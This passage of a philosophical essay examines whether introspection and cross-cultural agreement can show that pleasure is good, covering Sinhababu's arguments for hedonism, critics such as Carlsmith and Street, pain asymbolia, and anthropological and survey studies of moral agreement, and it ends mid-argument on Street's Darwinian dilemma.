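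Sinhababu makes a similar point against philosophers who trust moral intuition because intuition is reliable in mathematics. He says that testimony is generally reliable, but that this is no reason to believe a compulsive gambler about the next spin of the roulette wheel. He can reply that moral disagreement has shown intuition to be unreliable in ethics, whereas nothing comparable counts against introspection. But introspection's record on brightness and loudness is a reason to trust it about goodness only if noticing that a pleasure is good is the same kind of task as noticing brightness or loudness.

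### Pleasant, liked or good?

A man in a hot bath can tell by attending to his experience that it is pleasant and that he wants it to continue. It is less clear whether he can also tell that it is good, if "good" means more than that he is enjoying it.

Joseph Carlsmith argued in 2022 that hedonists conflate two senses of "feels good". Everyone agrees that pleasure feels good in the descriptive sense, but calling it good in the normative sense means that there is reason to promote it. A nihilist can enjoy a bath as much as anyone and still deny that there is any reason to promote pleasure.

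His objection takes different forms for non-naturalists and naturalists. For non-naturalists, introspection may put the man in direct contact with his pleasure, but the pleasure is a natural fact and its goodness is not. If the non-natural property of goodness belonged to eating bricks instead, the bath would feel the same, and he would still believe that his pleasure was good. His belief is therefore no evidence of which things are good.

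A non-naturalist could add that people have a further faculty, such as rational intuition, that detects goodness itself, but then hedonism has no special advantage. In Carlsmith's example, Allan puts Phoebe into a machine that will give her great pleasure, against her firm refusal, and a witness has the intuition that this is wrong. If intuition can reveal that pleasure is good, it might equally reveal that Allan has wronged Phoebe, whatever she feels inside the machine.

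Naturalists do not face this gap, but they do have to say which natural property goodness is, and introspection is poorly suited to this. Someone can taste salt every day without learning that it is sodium chloride. Likewise, someone can know pleasure as closely as anyone could and still not know whether "good" refers to it. Rawlette answers this with a claim about the concept of goodness, but Carlsmith points out that the argument then depends entirely on that claim. Nobody can confirm it by paying closer attention to a pleasant bath. Naturalists like Boyd, who identify goodness with something else, can also investigate their candidate empirically, so pleasure is not uniquely easy to know about.

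Sinhababu answers that if goodness is pleasure, then whoever detects pleasure has detected goodness, and he uses his other argument, the Universality Argument, to show that the two are identical. This answer is consistent, but it means that introspection no longer supports the identity on its own. He also says that he occasionally doubts whether pleasure is good, and that eating or drinking something pleasant convinces him again, but a critic can say that the experience only reminded him how much he likes pleasure.

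Even if the man in the bath discovers that his pleasure is good, it might be good only for him. Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, separates the claim that my headache gives me a reason to take an aspirin from the claim that it gives everyone a reason to bring me one. Sinhababu thinks the step to other people is easy, because if I find that my experiences of sound have volume, I should expect yours to have volume too, and the same goes for the goodness of pleasure. This inference is reasonable if goodness is a feature of the experience, as volume is. But if I noticed only that I had a reason to stay in the bath, I can infer only that you have a reason to stay in yours. An alien that reasoned this way would know that its own pain was bad for it and that ours was bad for us, but it might see no reason to spare us pain.

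### Errors of introspection

People are often wrong even about their present visual experience. Most think they see clearly across a wide area. In an exercise that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has used, a person stares straight ahead while slowly bringing a playing card in from the edge of vision. The card has to come surprisingly close to the centre before its suit and value are clear. Schwitzgebel argued in 2008 that people are also unreliable about their emotions and about what it is like to think.

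Sinhababu replies that in most of these cases people make the mistake by reasoning about what their experience is probably like, not by introspecting. This fits the playing card case well, since people may assume they see everything clearly because whatever they look at is clear, and they correct themselves once they pay attention. He adds that even Schwitzgebel accepts that people can tell when they are in serious pain. *Introspective Insecurity* also finds that Schwitzgebel's argument falls short in several ways, and suggests why some kinds of experience are harder to introspect than others.

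We can therefore be fairly confident that introspection about severe pain is reliable. But Schwitzgebel concedes only that people know they are in pain, and the hedonist needs them to know that the pain is bad in a sense beyond being unpleasant. Critics of hedonism can also use the explanation of introspective error that Schwitzgebel's critics give. People want pleasure and expect to find that it deserves to be wanted, which may be why they believe that introspection shows it to be good.

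Memory is a less reliable guide to pleasure and pain than present attention. In 1993 Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had 32 volunteers hold one hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial the volunteers did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for an extra half minute while the water became slightly less cold. When asked which trial they would repeat, 22 chose the longer one, although it contained more pain. The result does not affect Sinhababu's argument, which relies on reports made during the experience, the kind Kahneman also preferred. But it matters for anyone who has to learn about pain from what people say afterwards.

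Some people who have thought hard about their own pleasures deny that introspection reveals a feeling common to all pleasures. Fred Feldman, for example, thinks that different pleasures have almost nothing in common as feelings. Sinhababu answers that very different pleasures can still share a quality, just as a lemon and a sunny sky look very different but are both bright. He adds that if Feldman is right, there are several kinds of pleasure with several kinds of goodness.

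Tranquilists are harder to answer. They think an experience is as good as it can be when it contains no craving for anything to change, so intense pleasure is no better than calm contentment. Sinhababu explains that some people think their pleasures are bad because another process has overridden introspection, as when guilt about sex leads someone to condemn sexual pleasure, but tranquilists need not feel guilty about anything. He could say that a theory has misled them, but they could say the same of him. This disagreement shows that attending to pleasure is not enough to make everyone agree about its value, though it is far narrower than the disagreement about genocide and so does not show that introspection is generally unreliable.

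### The Universality Argument

Sinhababu, in *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, argues for the identity of goodness and pleasure without appealing to what introspection reveals:

1. Something is good if and only if it should please all possible moral perceivers.
2. Something should please a perceiver if and only if it makes that perceiver's pleasure accurate.
3. Pleasure, and nothing else, makes pleasure accurate for all possible moral perceivers.
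4. So something is good if and only if it is pleasure.

A moral perceiver is any being that can have pleasant or unpleasant feelings and take them to represent objective features of the world. These include aliens and even fictional creatures such as hobbits. Sinhababu claims that good things should please all moral perceivers, not that they do, since their tastes differ enormously. He analyses other moral ideas similarly. A wrong action, for example, is one that anyone should feel guilty about having done.

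Sinhababu's account of "should" is the most unusual part of his argument. Most philosophers use the word in ethics to talk about what people have reason to do, and such reasons are hard to find among natural facts. Sinhababu starts from feelings, which he thinks represent the world as sensations do. Someone looking at a triangle should have the experience of seeing a triangle, not a trapezoid. This "should" requires only that the experience match its object. If hope and horror also represent things, they should be accurate in the same sense.

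One common theory is that an experience, such as pleasure, represents whatever systematically causes it, as a rising thermometer indicates heat. Sinhababu rejects this theory for moral feelings because different things please different creatures. Company might cause most of a human's pleasure and solitude most of an alien's. Their pleasures would then be accurate about different things, and there would be nothing that all perceivers would be right to take pleasure in. Theories on which a community's standards or a person's conscience determine which feelings are accurate have the same result. Moral Twin Earth raises the same problem for the causal theory of moral words.

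He proposes that pleasure represents by resemblance. A portrait is accurate if it looks like the sitter, a quotation if it repeats the same words, and "vroom" if it sounds like a car. Empathy is accurate if the empathiser feels what the other person feels. By this standard, pleasure accurately represents other pleasure, whatever caused it and whoever feels it, because all pleasures are alike in being pleasant. When a human and an alien each hope that a stranger will be happy, the pleasure in both hopes matches the stranger's happiness. Horror at a famine is accurate because horror and starvation are both unpleasant. Resemblance can therefore explain how everybody's moral feelings represent the same thing, which causes could not.

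However, many representations do not work by resemblance. A hiker's fear of a cliff is accurate if the cliff is dangerous, even though the cliff is not afraid. The word "loud" can accurately describe a noise even when someone whispers it. Sinhababu's examples all come from kinds of representation in which resemblance matters, so they do not show that pleasure represents in this way. Hope also resembles other things in many ways, such as resembling dread in being about an uncertain future, so we need a reason to think that its pleasantness is the feature that has to match.

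Sinhababu's main reason for holding that pleasure represents by resemblance is that no other natural standard would make all perceivers' pleasures accurate about one thing. This will persuade people who already believe in a universal morality, but an error theorist can accept his definitions of "good" and "should", deny that pleasure represents by resemblance, and conclude that nothing is good. Sinhababu compares his critics to alchemists who refused to believe that water is made of two gases, which is also counterintuitive. But chemists could burn hydrogen in oxygen and collect the water, and no similar demonstration shows that hope is accurate when it resembles its object.

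He also uses each argument to defend the other. When someone objects that introspection cannot detect moral value, he cites the Universality Argument to show that moral value is pleasure. When someone objects that things other than pleasure are good, he cites the Reliability Argument to show that beliefs in other goods are unreliable. If both objections have force, neither argument succeeds by itself, and using each to defend the other adds no evidence for either.

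### Do unpleasant feelings cause moral beliefs?

Sinhababu supports the comparison between feelings and sensations by citing experiments in which people judged actions more harshly when the room smelled bad or their questionnaire was annoying to read. He compares this to a yellow light that makes a white wall look yellow. If an unrelated unpleasant feeling can make an act seem worse, moral beliefs apparently come from feelings the way beliefs about colour come from visual experience.

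The evidence about disgust is weaker than it looked when the first of these studies appeared. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined 50 published and unpublished studies in which experimenters disgusted people with something irrelevant before or while they made moral judgments. On average, disgust made the judgments more severe by 0.11 standard deviations, so a typical disgusted participant was harsher than about 54% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect. Tastes and smells had the largest effects.

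Even this small effect may not be real. Researchers are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the estimate fell to −0.01. They add that design flaws in many studies make 0.11 an upper limit. Their analysis doesn't cover the study of annoying questionnaires, which didn't involve disgust, but it removes most of the support for the claim about smells.

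The result leaves room for other links between feeling and judgment. Landy and Goodwin distinguish the claim that disgust makes judgments harsher from the claim that wrongdoing elicits disgust, for which they find better though imperfect evidence. An onlooker's horror at a burning cat might shape her judgment even if a smell in the room would not, because the horror is a response to the act. The patients with prefrontal cortex damage are some evidence that such emotions matter. Sinhababu therefore loses an experimental argument for his view of moral feelings, but the view may still be true. He also loses some evidence for his claim that ordinary moral judgment is unreliable, as it would be if it changed with the smell of the room.

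### Is pain bad only because we mind it?

Both of Sinhababu's arguments treat the badness of pain as an objective fact. Sharon Street, well known for her broader Darwinian argument against realism about value, thinks pain's badness depends on our attitudes. She asks realists whether a sensation can be a pain if the creature feeling it does not react against it at all.

If realists say that pain can be felt without being disliked, then people might have enjoyed pain as they enjoy a massage. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a drug that makes him like the sensation in his leg. He still has good reasons to let the leg heal, such as wanting to walk, but it is hard to believe that the sensation itself gives him a reason to get rid of it. Evolution also explains why nearly everyone dislikes such sensations, whether or not they are bad, since animals that enjoyed breaking their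 bones would have left few descendants.

Realists could instead say that a sensation is a pain only if the creature reacts against it. Street describes this reaction as unreflectively taking the sensation to be bad. The badness of pain would then depend on an evaluative attitude, so she concludes that realists who say this have given up the claim that pain is bad independently of attitudes.

Skarsaune replies that Street uses one description for four different states: disliking a sensation, feeling a push to stop it, believing that one has a reason to stop it, and believing that it is bad. Animals without concepts can be in pain, so pain can't require beliefs about reasons or value, though it may well require dislike. But realists such as Parfit never denied that the badness of pain depends on dislike in this way, and Parfit's own account of pain mentions dislike. Realists deny that anyone's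 judgment makes pain bad. According to Skarsaune, someone in pain who judges that the pain isn't bad is mistaken, except perhaps in a few unusual cases.

This reply seems right about what realism requires. Loneliness, for example, depends on a person's attitudes, because a man is lonely only if he minds being alone. Yet he can be wrong about whether he is lonely, and his neighbours' opinions don't settle it. The badness of pain can be stance-independent in the same way, because disliking a sensation is different from having a view about whether pain is bad.

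Skarsaune also explains how evolution could have led creatures to true beliefs about value without selecting for moral insight. Animals that enjoyed nourishing food pursued it harder and left more offspring. If pleasure is usually good for whoever feels it, then by making these animals enjoy food, evolution both made it good for them and led them to value it. He calls this a "pre-established harmony" between values and beliefs about them. On this account, a species on another planet that had evolved to enjoy solitude would be right to value it for the same reason that humans are right to value company, because each species enjoys what it values.

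The explanation depends on the assumption that pleasure is usually good, which Skarsaune acknowledges he does not try to prove. He argues that if the assumption is false, a great many of our beliefs about value are false anyway, including the belief that we have more reason to eat food we like than food we dislike. This is a fair defence against Street, but it gives someone who doubts that pleasure is good no reason to believe it.

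### Pain that patients do not mind

Street's question has a real counterpart in pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people feel pain but are not bothered by it. *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (2020) describes a patient with the condition as knowing everything there is to know about her pain without suffering from it. In 1988, Marcelo Berthier and colleagues reported on six people who had the condition after damage to one side of the brain. They could feel painful stimuli but did not pull away or show the usual distress, and they reacted little or not at all to threatening gestures.

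People with asymbolia therefore differ from those born unable to feel pain. The condition also seems to involve more than the loss of an unpleasant feeling. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) presents a computer model in which pain can lose its unpleasantness while the reflex to withdraw remains. The paper notes that asymbolia matches the model only loosely, because these patients often fail to withdraw.

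Philosophers disagree about what patients with pain asymbolia have lost. Nikola Grahek concluded that they feel pain without its unpleasantness. If so, the condition poses no problem for hedonists. Introspection normally reveals the badness of unpleasantness, not of pain as such, so these patients find nothing bad about their pain. Colin Klein suggested that they have instead lost their normal concern for their bodies, which would explain why they also ignore threats. On this interpretation, the sensation might be much the same as before. Its badness would then have depended on the patients' concern for their bodies, and attending to the sensation alone would never have revealed it.

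Patients with brain damage who say that something hurts but doesn't bother them could lack the unpleasant feeling, or they could still have it but have stopped caring about it. Most of them remember ordinary pain from before the damage, so they are about as well placed as anyone to compare it with what they feel now, but their reports don't settle which is true. This is a problem for the Reliability Argument. If introspection plainly showed that badness is a feature of the feeling, as brightness is a feature of seeing a lemon, it should be easier to tell the two conditions apart.

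### What other minds could learn about value

Sinhababu's view predicts that creatures that feel pleasure and can introspect well will independently come to believe that pleasure is good, however much their bodies and societies differ. This is more agreement than most naturalist theories predict. But such agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement about a cube. Pleasure attracts the creatures that feel it, so they would probably call it good whether or not it had any value beyond being liked.

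Different kinds of minds might also agree about morality without acting alike. Sinhababu thinks moral beliefs cannot motivate anyone by themselves, and gives the example of people who keep eating meat although they believe it is wrong. An alien could therefore believe that human suffering is bad without wanting to prevent it.

A creature with no pleasant or unpleasant feelings could not learn what they are like through introspection. Sinhababu says that without feelings like hope and guilt, people would find goodness as hard to understand as yellow is for someone who has never seen it. He applies this to psychopaths, who he thinks are too deficient in moral feeling to acquire moral concepts from their own experience. His evidence is an anecdote from Robert Hare about a man who praised his mother warmly and insulted her a moment later. The studies of prison inmates suggest that psychopaths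 classify acts much as other people do, though they may have learned to do so from others. Psychopaths also feel pleasure, so they are not good examples of a mind without feelings.

Such a mind could learn about value by testimony, as a blind person learns that ripe tomatoes are red. It would first have to decide whom to trust, because humans would tell it that many different things are good. It could follow the Reliability Argument and test human introspection on other subjects, for example by comparing people's reports of a light's brightness with measurements of the light and of their brains. If the reports were accurate, it might believe people about pleasure too. But the same doubts would remain about whether being reliable about brightness makes people reliable about goodness, and it could not check by its own introspection. Its agreement would not be further evidence, since it would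 only be repeating what we had told it.

Inference from behaviour would take a mind without feelings less far. It could see that rats work for sugar and that injured dogs guard their wounds, and infer that some inner states attract animals and others repel them. But a simple machine can also approach one thing and avoid another, presumably without feeling anything. *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* proposes that to find out whether a machine feels pain, we need to understand how it works. The paper calls present-day robots pain-asymbolic, though the comparison is loose because asymbolic patients do feel something. With a good theory of how feelings arise, a mind without feelings might identify pleasure in other creatures and predict what would cause it. To learn that pleasure was good, it would still need testimony, or an argument that goodness and pleasure are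 identical that did not rely on introspection.

A mind that could not feel pleasure or displeasure, and had never encountered a creature that could, would have no testimony or behaviour as evidence of these feelings. On Sinhababu's view, it could then know nothing about value, however well it reasoned. Pleasure elsewhere would still be good. But the standard that is meant to hold for all possible moral perceivers would not apply to this mind, because nothing could please or displease it.

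## Agreement and disagreement among human societies

Introspection can at most reveal the value of a person's own experiences. But most moral beliefs concern how people should treat each other, and whole societies have disagreed about that. Near the end of the *Odyssey*, Odysseus kills the men who have been courting his wife. His son Telemachus then hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and sleeping with the suitors. As Sinhababu points out, nobody in the poem thinks the women's deaths need avenging, and Homer treats them as a minor event in a happy ending.

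### Two arguments from disagreement

Mackie argued that moral disagreement is evidence that there are no objective values. He thought moral codes differ because ways of life differ. People approve of monogamy, for example, because they live in monogamous societies, not the other way round. A realist has to say that most societies perceived the moral facts badly, which Mackie considered a worse explanation.

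Sinhababu, by contrast, allows that there may be moral facts. As in his defence of introspection, he uses disagreement to argue that people's usual ways of forming moral beliefs are unreliable. He concludes that people should give up all their moral beliefs except the belief that pleasure is good and whatever follows from it. He argues that other people's mistakes give each person a reason to doubt their own beliefs. People who have never seen their own appendix have good reason to think they have one, he points out, because surgeons have found one in others. In the same way, if most people's moral beliefs contain many errors, any one person's probably do too.

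Mackie's argument may also rule out colours and numbers, since they too are hard to fit into our best explanations of what people believe. Sinhababu's argument avoids this problem because people disagree much less about colours and numbers. But he has no precise way to say how much disagreement is too much, and a relativist would deny that one side in every moral disagreement must be wrong. Both arguments also depend on how much societies really disagree, which anthropologists have tried to find out.

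### What 60 societies praise

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They predicted that people everywhere would judge seven kinds of cooperative behaviour to be good. They used a standard sample of 60 societies from around the world, taken from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of anthropologists' writings. The archive has at least 1,200 pages of reliable material on each of these societies, including work by a trained ethnographer who lived there for more than a year.

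Their searches for material on ethics and norms produced 3,460 paragraphs. Two of the researchers read them all and recorded whether each one presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs they had found relevant. The two sets of codes agreed moderately well overall but poorly on fairness, and the three coders settled their differences by discussion. Of the final 962 observations, 961 presented the behaviour as morally good.

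| Behaviour | Paragraphs that present it as good | Societies where coders found this |
|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 214 | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 73% |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 72% |
| Being brave | 101 | 53% |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 58% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 15% |
| Respecting property | 218 | 90% |

The one exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who reportedly admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one. Seven other paragraphs describe the Chuuk as approving of respect for property. Coders found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive, so some behaviours may have low percentages only because ethnographers did not mention them.

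However, the coding rules made positive results easy to get. A mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" was enough to count as approval, whereas a negative result required an ethnographer to report that people condemned such things. The study is therefore good evidence that few societies condemn these behaviours in general, but weaker evidence that nearly all societies praise them.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the analysis to 256 societies, including the original 60. They compiled lists of words associated with each value, such as "clan" for family and "ownership" for property, and had a computer count these words in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. They found evidence of most of the seven values in most of the societies, with only small differences between regions.

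The larger sample adds less than it seems to, because the computer was a poor substitute for the human coders. In 2,436 paragraphs from the original societies, the coders had found approval of helping kin in 138. The computer identified 110 of these but also flagged 469 others, so fewer than one in five of the paragraphs it flagged were correct. It classified about 80% of all paragraphs correctly, but flagging none of them would have been correct for 94%. It also cannot tell approval from disapproval, because it gives "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" the same score.

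Alfano and colleagues read some of the paragraphs themselves and found apparent counterexamples. The !Kung of southern Africa did not value fighting and admired healers instead. Bedouin were proud of stealing an enemy's cattle, and one group of Pashtun encouraged their children to steal. Alfano and colleagues suggest that in such cases one of the seven values competes with another. This is plausible for the Bedouin, whose raids took courage. But if every counterexample is explained as a conflict between the seven values, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the claim that they are universal.

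### The same values in a different order

Curry and colleagues could record whether a society judged a behaviour good, but not how much it mattered there. They had the impression that societies ranked the values differently. Some put family before the group and others did the reverse. Some felt an overwhelming duty to take revenge, while others cared more about keeping the peace.

Two societies could share all seven values and still disagree whenever the values conflict, because seven values can be ranked in 5,040 orders. Confucius taught that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi taught that a son should follow what is right rather than follow his father. The philosopher David Wong, who mentions this example in a comment published with the study, doubts that such conflicts always have a single correct resolution.

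The categories are also broad enough to hide disagreements. Coders counted both seeking revenge and forgiving people who apologise as reciprocity. They counted respect for property no matter who could own what, and Curry and colleagues note that societies differed over whether people could own each other. A slaveholder and an abolitionist can both believe in respecting property, so societies that disagreed about slavery could have produced the same results.

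A realist can accept some differences in how societies rank values. Loyalty to kin may deserve more weight where there are no courts or police, just as people need more salt in a hot climate. Curry and colleagues also expect societies to rank the values according to the problems they face, but lacked the data to test this.

### How realists explain disagreement

Boyd and Brink do not think realism implies that everyone will agree. They point out that many moral disputes depend on factual ones. People who hanged witches, for example, believed that witches killed their neighbours by magic. Self-interest can also distort moral beliefs, as it presumably did for slaveholders. Some questions may be hard because the considerations on each side are equally strong, or because there is no fact of the matter. Brink adds that scientists also disagree, and that realists need only claim that most moral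 disputes could in principle be resolved.

Sinhababu replies that factual disagreements often result from moral ones. Someone who already believes that one race should rule another will easily believe that the second race is less intelligent. Similarly, people with different moral views read their own opinions into the same religious text. He is probably right that this is common. But if slaveholders needed to believe that their slaves were inferior, they may have accepted that it would be wrong to enslave their equals, in which case they shared some moral principle with their critics.

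Richard Brandt looked for a moral disagreement that did not come from different beliefs about the facts. In the 1940s he studied the ethics of the Hopi, a Native American people in Arizona. He learned that Hopi children tied strings to birds' legs and played so roughly that the birds seldom lived long, and that adults did not object. Brandt looked for signs that the Hopi believed birds feel no pain, or that animals are rewarded after death for their suffering, but found none. He concluded that groups can agree about the facts of a case and still judge it differently.

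The realists' other explanations do not seem to help much either. The adults gained little from the game, and most outsiders would not consider it a hard case. Brandt's finding does not conflict with the results on cooperation, because although the Hopi are one of the 60 societies in Curry and colleagues' sample, none of the seven behaviours concerns the treatment of animals.

Michele Moody-Adams criticised Brandt's conclusion in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997). She doubted he could show that the Hopi and their critics were judging the same act, because people's understanding of an act depends on many other beliefs, which an outsider may not know to ask about. She also doubted that a few informants can speak for a whole culture, because its members disagree with each other and criticise its customs. These are good reasons to be cautious about Brandt's conclusion, but they also apply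 to the evidence for agreement, since people in 60 societies may not mean the same thing by loyalty or respect.

### Insults in the American South

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) defended the argument from disagreement using research from a single country, where these problems of interpretation are less serious. They drew on *Culture of Honor* (1996), in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued that white men in the American South are more likely than Northerners to think an insult calls for violence.

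In one experiment, a man bumped into some male students at the University of Michigan and swore at them. Levels of cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, rose by an average of 79% in insulted Southerners, compared with 42% in Southerners who weren't insulted. In Northerners, they rose by 33% after an insult and 39% without one.

In another study, the researchers sent employers letters from an imaginary job applicant who admitted to a past crime. In some letters he had killed a man who boasted of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to a fight. Employers in the South and West answered these letters more sympathetically than Northern employers did. Replies to the letters in which he had stolen cars showed no such difference.

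The employers who read about the killing had the same information, and none stood to gain by excusing it, so factual error and self-interest do not obviously explain the difference. Nisbett and Cohen traced it to the herders who settled much of the South. A thief can take a herd overnight, so where there was no sheriff nearby, a reputation for violence protected a family's animals. A realist can say that retaliation was sometimes justified in those conditions, and that people kept approving of it after the conditions changed.

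This is a reasonable answer to Mackie, because it explains the disagreement without denying that there are moral facts. But it implies that many people today hold the belief because of how their families once made a living rather than because of evidence that it is true, which is the kind of unreliability Sinhababu describes.

The study of employers is still limited evidence of moral disagreement. An employer can write a sympathetic letter without believing the killing was right, and Northerners and Southerners may differ only in how bad they think it was. Alfano and colleagues describe honour as combining reciprocity and heroism. Northerners presumably value both, so this may be another disagreement about how to rank shared values.

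### Are values becoming more alike?

If societies disagree mainly because they lack information or contact, they should agree more as education, trade and communication spread. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, looked for such a trend in the World Values Survey. They analysed 406,185 people's answers to 40 questions in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They put each country's average answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how widely the averages were spread.

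The spread increased on 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most on questions about personal freedom and obedience, and it more than doubled on whether homosexuality is justifiable. In Australia, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% in the country's first survey to 18% in its latest. In Pakistan, it rose from 32% to 49%.

The average increase across all 40 questions was small, and most of it happened in the earlier surveys. Neighbouring countries also became more similar to each other. Countries with similar religions tended to have similar values even after Jackson and Medvedev adjusted for wealth and location, so some of the disagreement may be about what God commands. Boyd and Brink could treat that as a factual dispute, but Sinhababu would ask why people believe God commands one thing rather than another.

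### Is the liberal trend a discovery?

Over a longer period, moral beliefs seem to have moved in one direction. Huemer (2016) argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that they have become more liberal, meaning that people increasingly recognise each other as moral equals, respect individual dignity and oppose unnecessary violence and coercion. Aristotle approved of waging war to capture slaves, but slavery is now illegal in every country. European murder rates have fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today, which Huemer thinks is partly because people now accept fewer reasons for killing.

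Huemer argues that this trend toward liberal values is hard to explain if moral beliefs are only products of genes, culture or emotion. Such causes could explain why a society holds particular values, but he does not think they explain why so many societies have changed in the same direction. He concludes that people are gradually discovering that liberal values are correct.

Huemer's argument would not establish naturalism even if it succeeded. He believes people learn moral truths through intuition, much as they learn mathematical ones, and he thinks it improbable that they learn them by observation. A naturalist would instead have to say, as Boyd did, that people learned from experience what slavery and freedom do to human lives.

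Hopster (2019) argues in *Explaining historical moral convergence* that the history is easier to explain if there are no mind-independent moral truths. One alternative explanation is wealth. *Cultures and Persons* reports a study of 49 nations by the political scientist Christian Welzel, in which increases in wealth predicted increases in support for individual freedom, and the reverse was also true. In *Testing Moral Progress*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that as people in industrial societies get richer, they return in many ways to the values of foragers. Huemer had objected that evolution has not had time to produce a gene that makes people liberal when they are rich, but such a gene may not be necessary. People who no longer fear famine or invasion may find it easier to tolerate others.

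Trade may also have contributed. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. Trust and universalist moral values, which apply to people in general and not only to one's own group, were more prominent in the folklore of groups that used money and traded with other communities. A merchant who cheats strangers loses customers, so he has a reason to treat them fairly whether or not they matter morally as much as his family.

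Societies also imitate each other, sometimes under pressure. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and seized slave ships, and within months Brazil passed a new law to stop the import of slaves. Brazil acted under British pressure, not because Brazilians had independently discovered that the trade was wrong. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues more generally from the fact that people can come to share moral beliefs for reasons other than rational argument, so realists who appeal to historical agreement also need evidence that people reached it for the right reasons. The book *Moral Teleology* accepts that there has been moral progress, but explains it by cultural evolution and denies that realism can account for it.

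None of these explanations rules out discovery, since wealth and trade also helped astronomers get telescopes. They count against discovery only if people would have become liberal even if liberal values were mistaken. On Huemer's theory, it seems they might have, because wealth and trade have no obvious connection with truths that people can know only by intuition. A naturalist like Boyd has a better answer. If goodness is a cluster of human goods, and people adopted liberal customs because they lived better under them, then they were responding to goodness. But this answer assumes that Boyd is right about what goodness is.

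The simplest versions of both explanations do not easily account for results from the World Values Survey. Income per person doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to $50,000. On Jackson and Medvedev's scale, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Wealth alone does not explain why the gap widened, and discovery explains it only if the moral truth was easier to find in Canada.

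Huemer could fairly reply that forty years is a short time, that both places moved in the liberal direction, and that questions about issues such as euthanasia do not directly test belief in moral equality. However, the growing similarity between neighbouring countries suggests that many people learn their values from those around them. The long decline of slavery and torture is real, but it gives little support to the idea that societies have independently discovered the same moral truths.

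### How many independent witnesses?

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of customs in more than 300 societies. Francis Galton asked how many of them had copied their customs from a common source. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem. If two villages descend from one that praised bravery, their agreement about bravery may provide little more evidence than the opinion of one village.

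A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If the values of any two societies in a sample of *n* have a correlation of *r*, the sample gives about as much information as this many independent societies:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If *r* were 0.1, to take an illustrative value, 60 societies would be worth about 8.7 independent ones, and 256 would be worth about 9.7. The equivalent number of independent societies would stay below 10 however many societies researchers added.

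Curry and colleagues used a sample that anthropologists designed to reduce this problem, but they acknowledge that some of it remains. Jackson and Medvedev found the same increase in differences after adjusting for how close countries are to each other. Such precautions reduce the effect of recent borrowing between neighbours, but not the effect of the ancestry that all humans share.

The people who described the societies may also have contributed to the apparent agreement. *Gods are watching and so what?* warns that databases coded from ethnographic writings have systematic gaps and represent cultures unevenly. Most of the archive that Curry and colleagues used is in English, so the ethnographers had to decide which local words to translate as "good" or "right". They presumably chose partly by noticing which words people used to praise things like caring for children, so some of the agreement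 may come from the translation.

Even 60 completely independent societies would all be human. Their members were all once helpless infants who needed adults to feed them, and all can suffer pain and bereavement. Natural selection may also have given them similar moral feelings. People in every society can taste that sugar is sweet, but cats cannot because they lack a working sweet receptor, and surveying more humans would not reveal this. Similarly, universal human approval of loyalty to kin would not show what a species without families would think of it.

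Human disagreement is better evidence than human agreement about the moral beliefs of minds very different from ours. People have the same senses and much the same emotions, and they can learn each other's languages, yet they have disagreed about slavery and revenge for thousands of years. Creatures that have less in common with us seem even less likely to come to share our moral beliefs. This inference fails if the main causes of our disagreements are peculiar to humans, such as a tendency to believe whatever favours our own family or tribe. Creatures with no families or tribes would not have that bias, although they might have others.

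## Evolution and the values of other species

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin predicted that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience once it became about as intelligent as humans, but he did not expect every animal's conscience to be the same. Worker bees kill their brothers, the drones, or drive them out of the hive to starve, and queens kill rival queens. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, Darwin wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

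The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied in 1872 that a superior bee would surely "aspire to a milder solution of the population question". Darwin doubted this because many human societies had limited their numbers by killing infant girls. Philosophers still disagree, as Sidgwick and Darwin did, about whether reflection can correct values that natural selection has produced.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

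A realist could say that the intelligent bees would be mistaken. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists should then worry about human values too, because natural selection has also shaped those. She asks why people in nearly every society make judgments like those on the left below rather than those on the right.

| What people tend to judge | What they could have judged |
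|---|---|
| If something would help me survive, I have a reason to do it. | If something would help me survive, I have a reason not to do it. |
| We owe more to our own children than to strangers. | We owe more to strangers than to our own children. |
| If someone treats me well, I should treat them well in return. | If someone treats me well, I should harm them in return. |
| Altruistic people deserve admiration. | Altruistic people deserve punishment. |

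Creatures that lived by the right-hand column would have neglected their children and attacked their allies, so they would have left few descendants. Street thinks our ancestors inherited simpler tendencies, like the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, rather than ready-made moral judgments. People can reflect on these tendencies and sometimes reject them, but if the tendencies had been different, most human values would have been different. If we had evolved like lions, for example, men might often feel called upon to kill children who were not their own, and the mothers might not hold it against them.

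In outline, her argument runs as follows:

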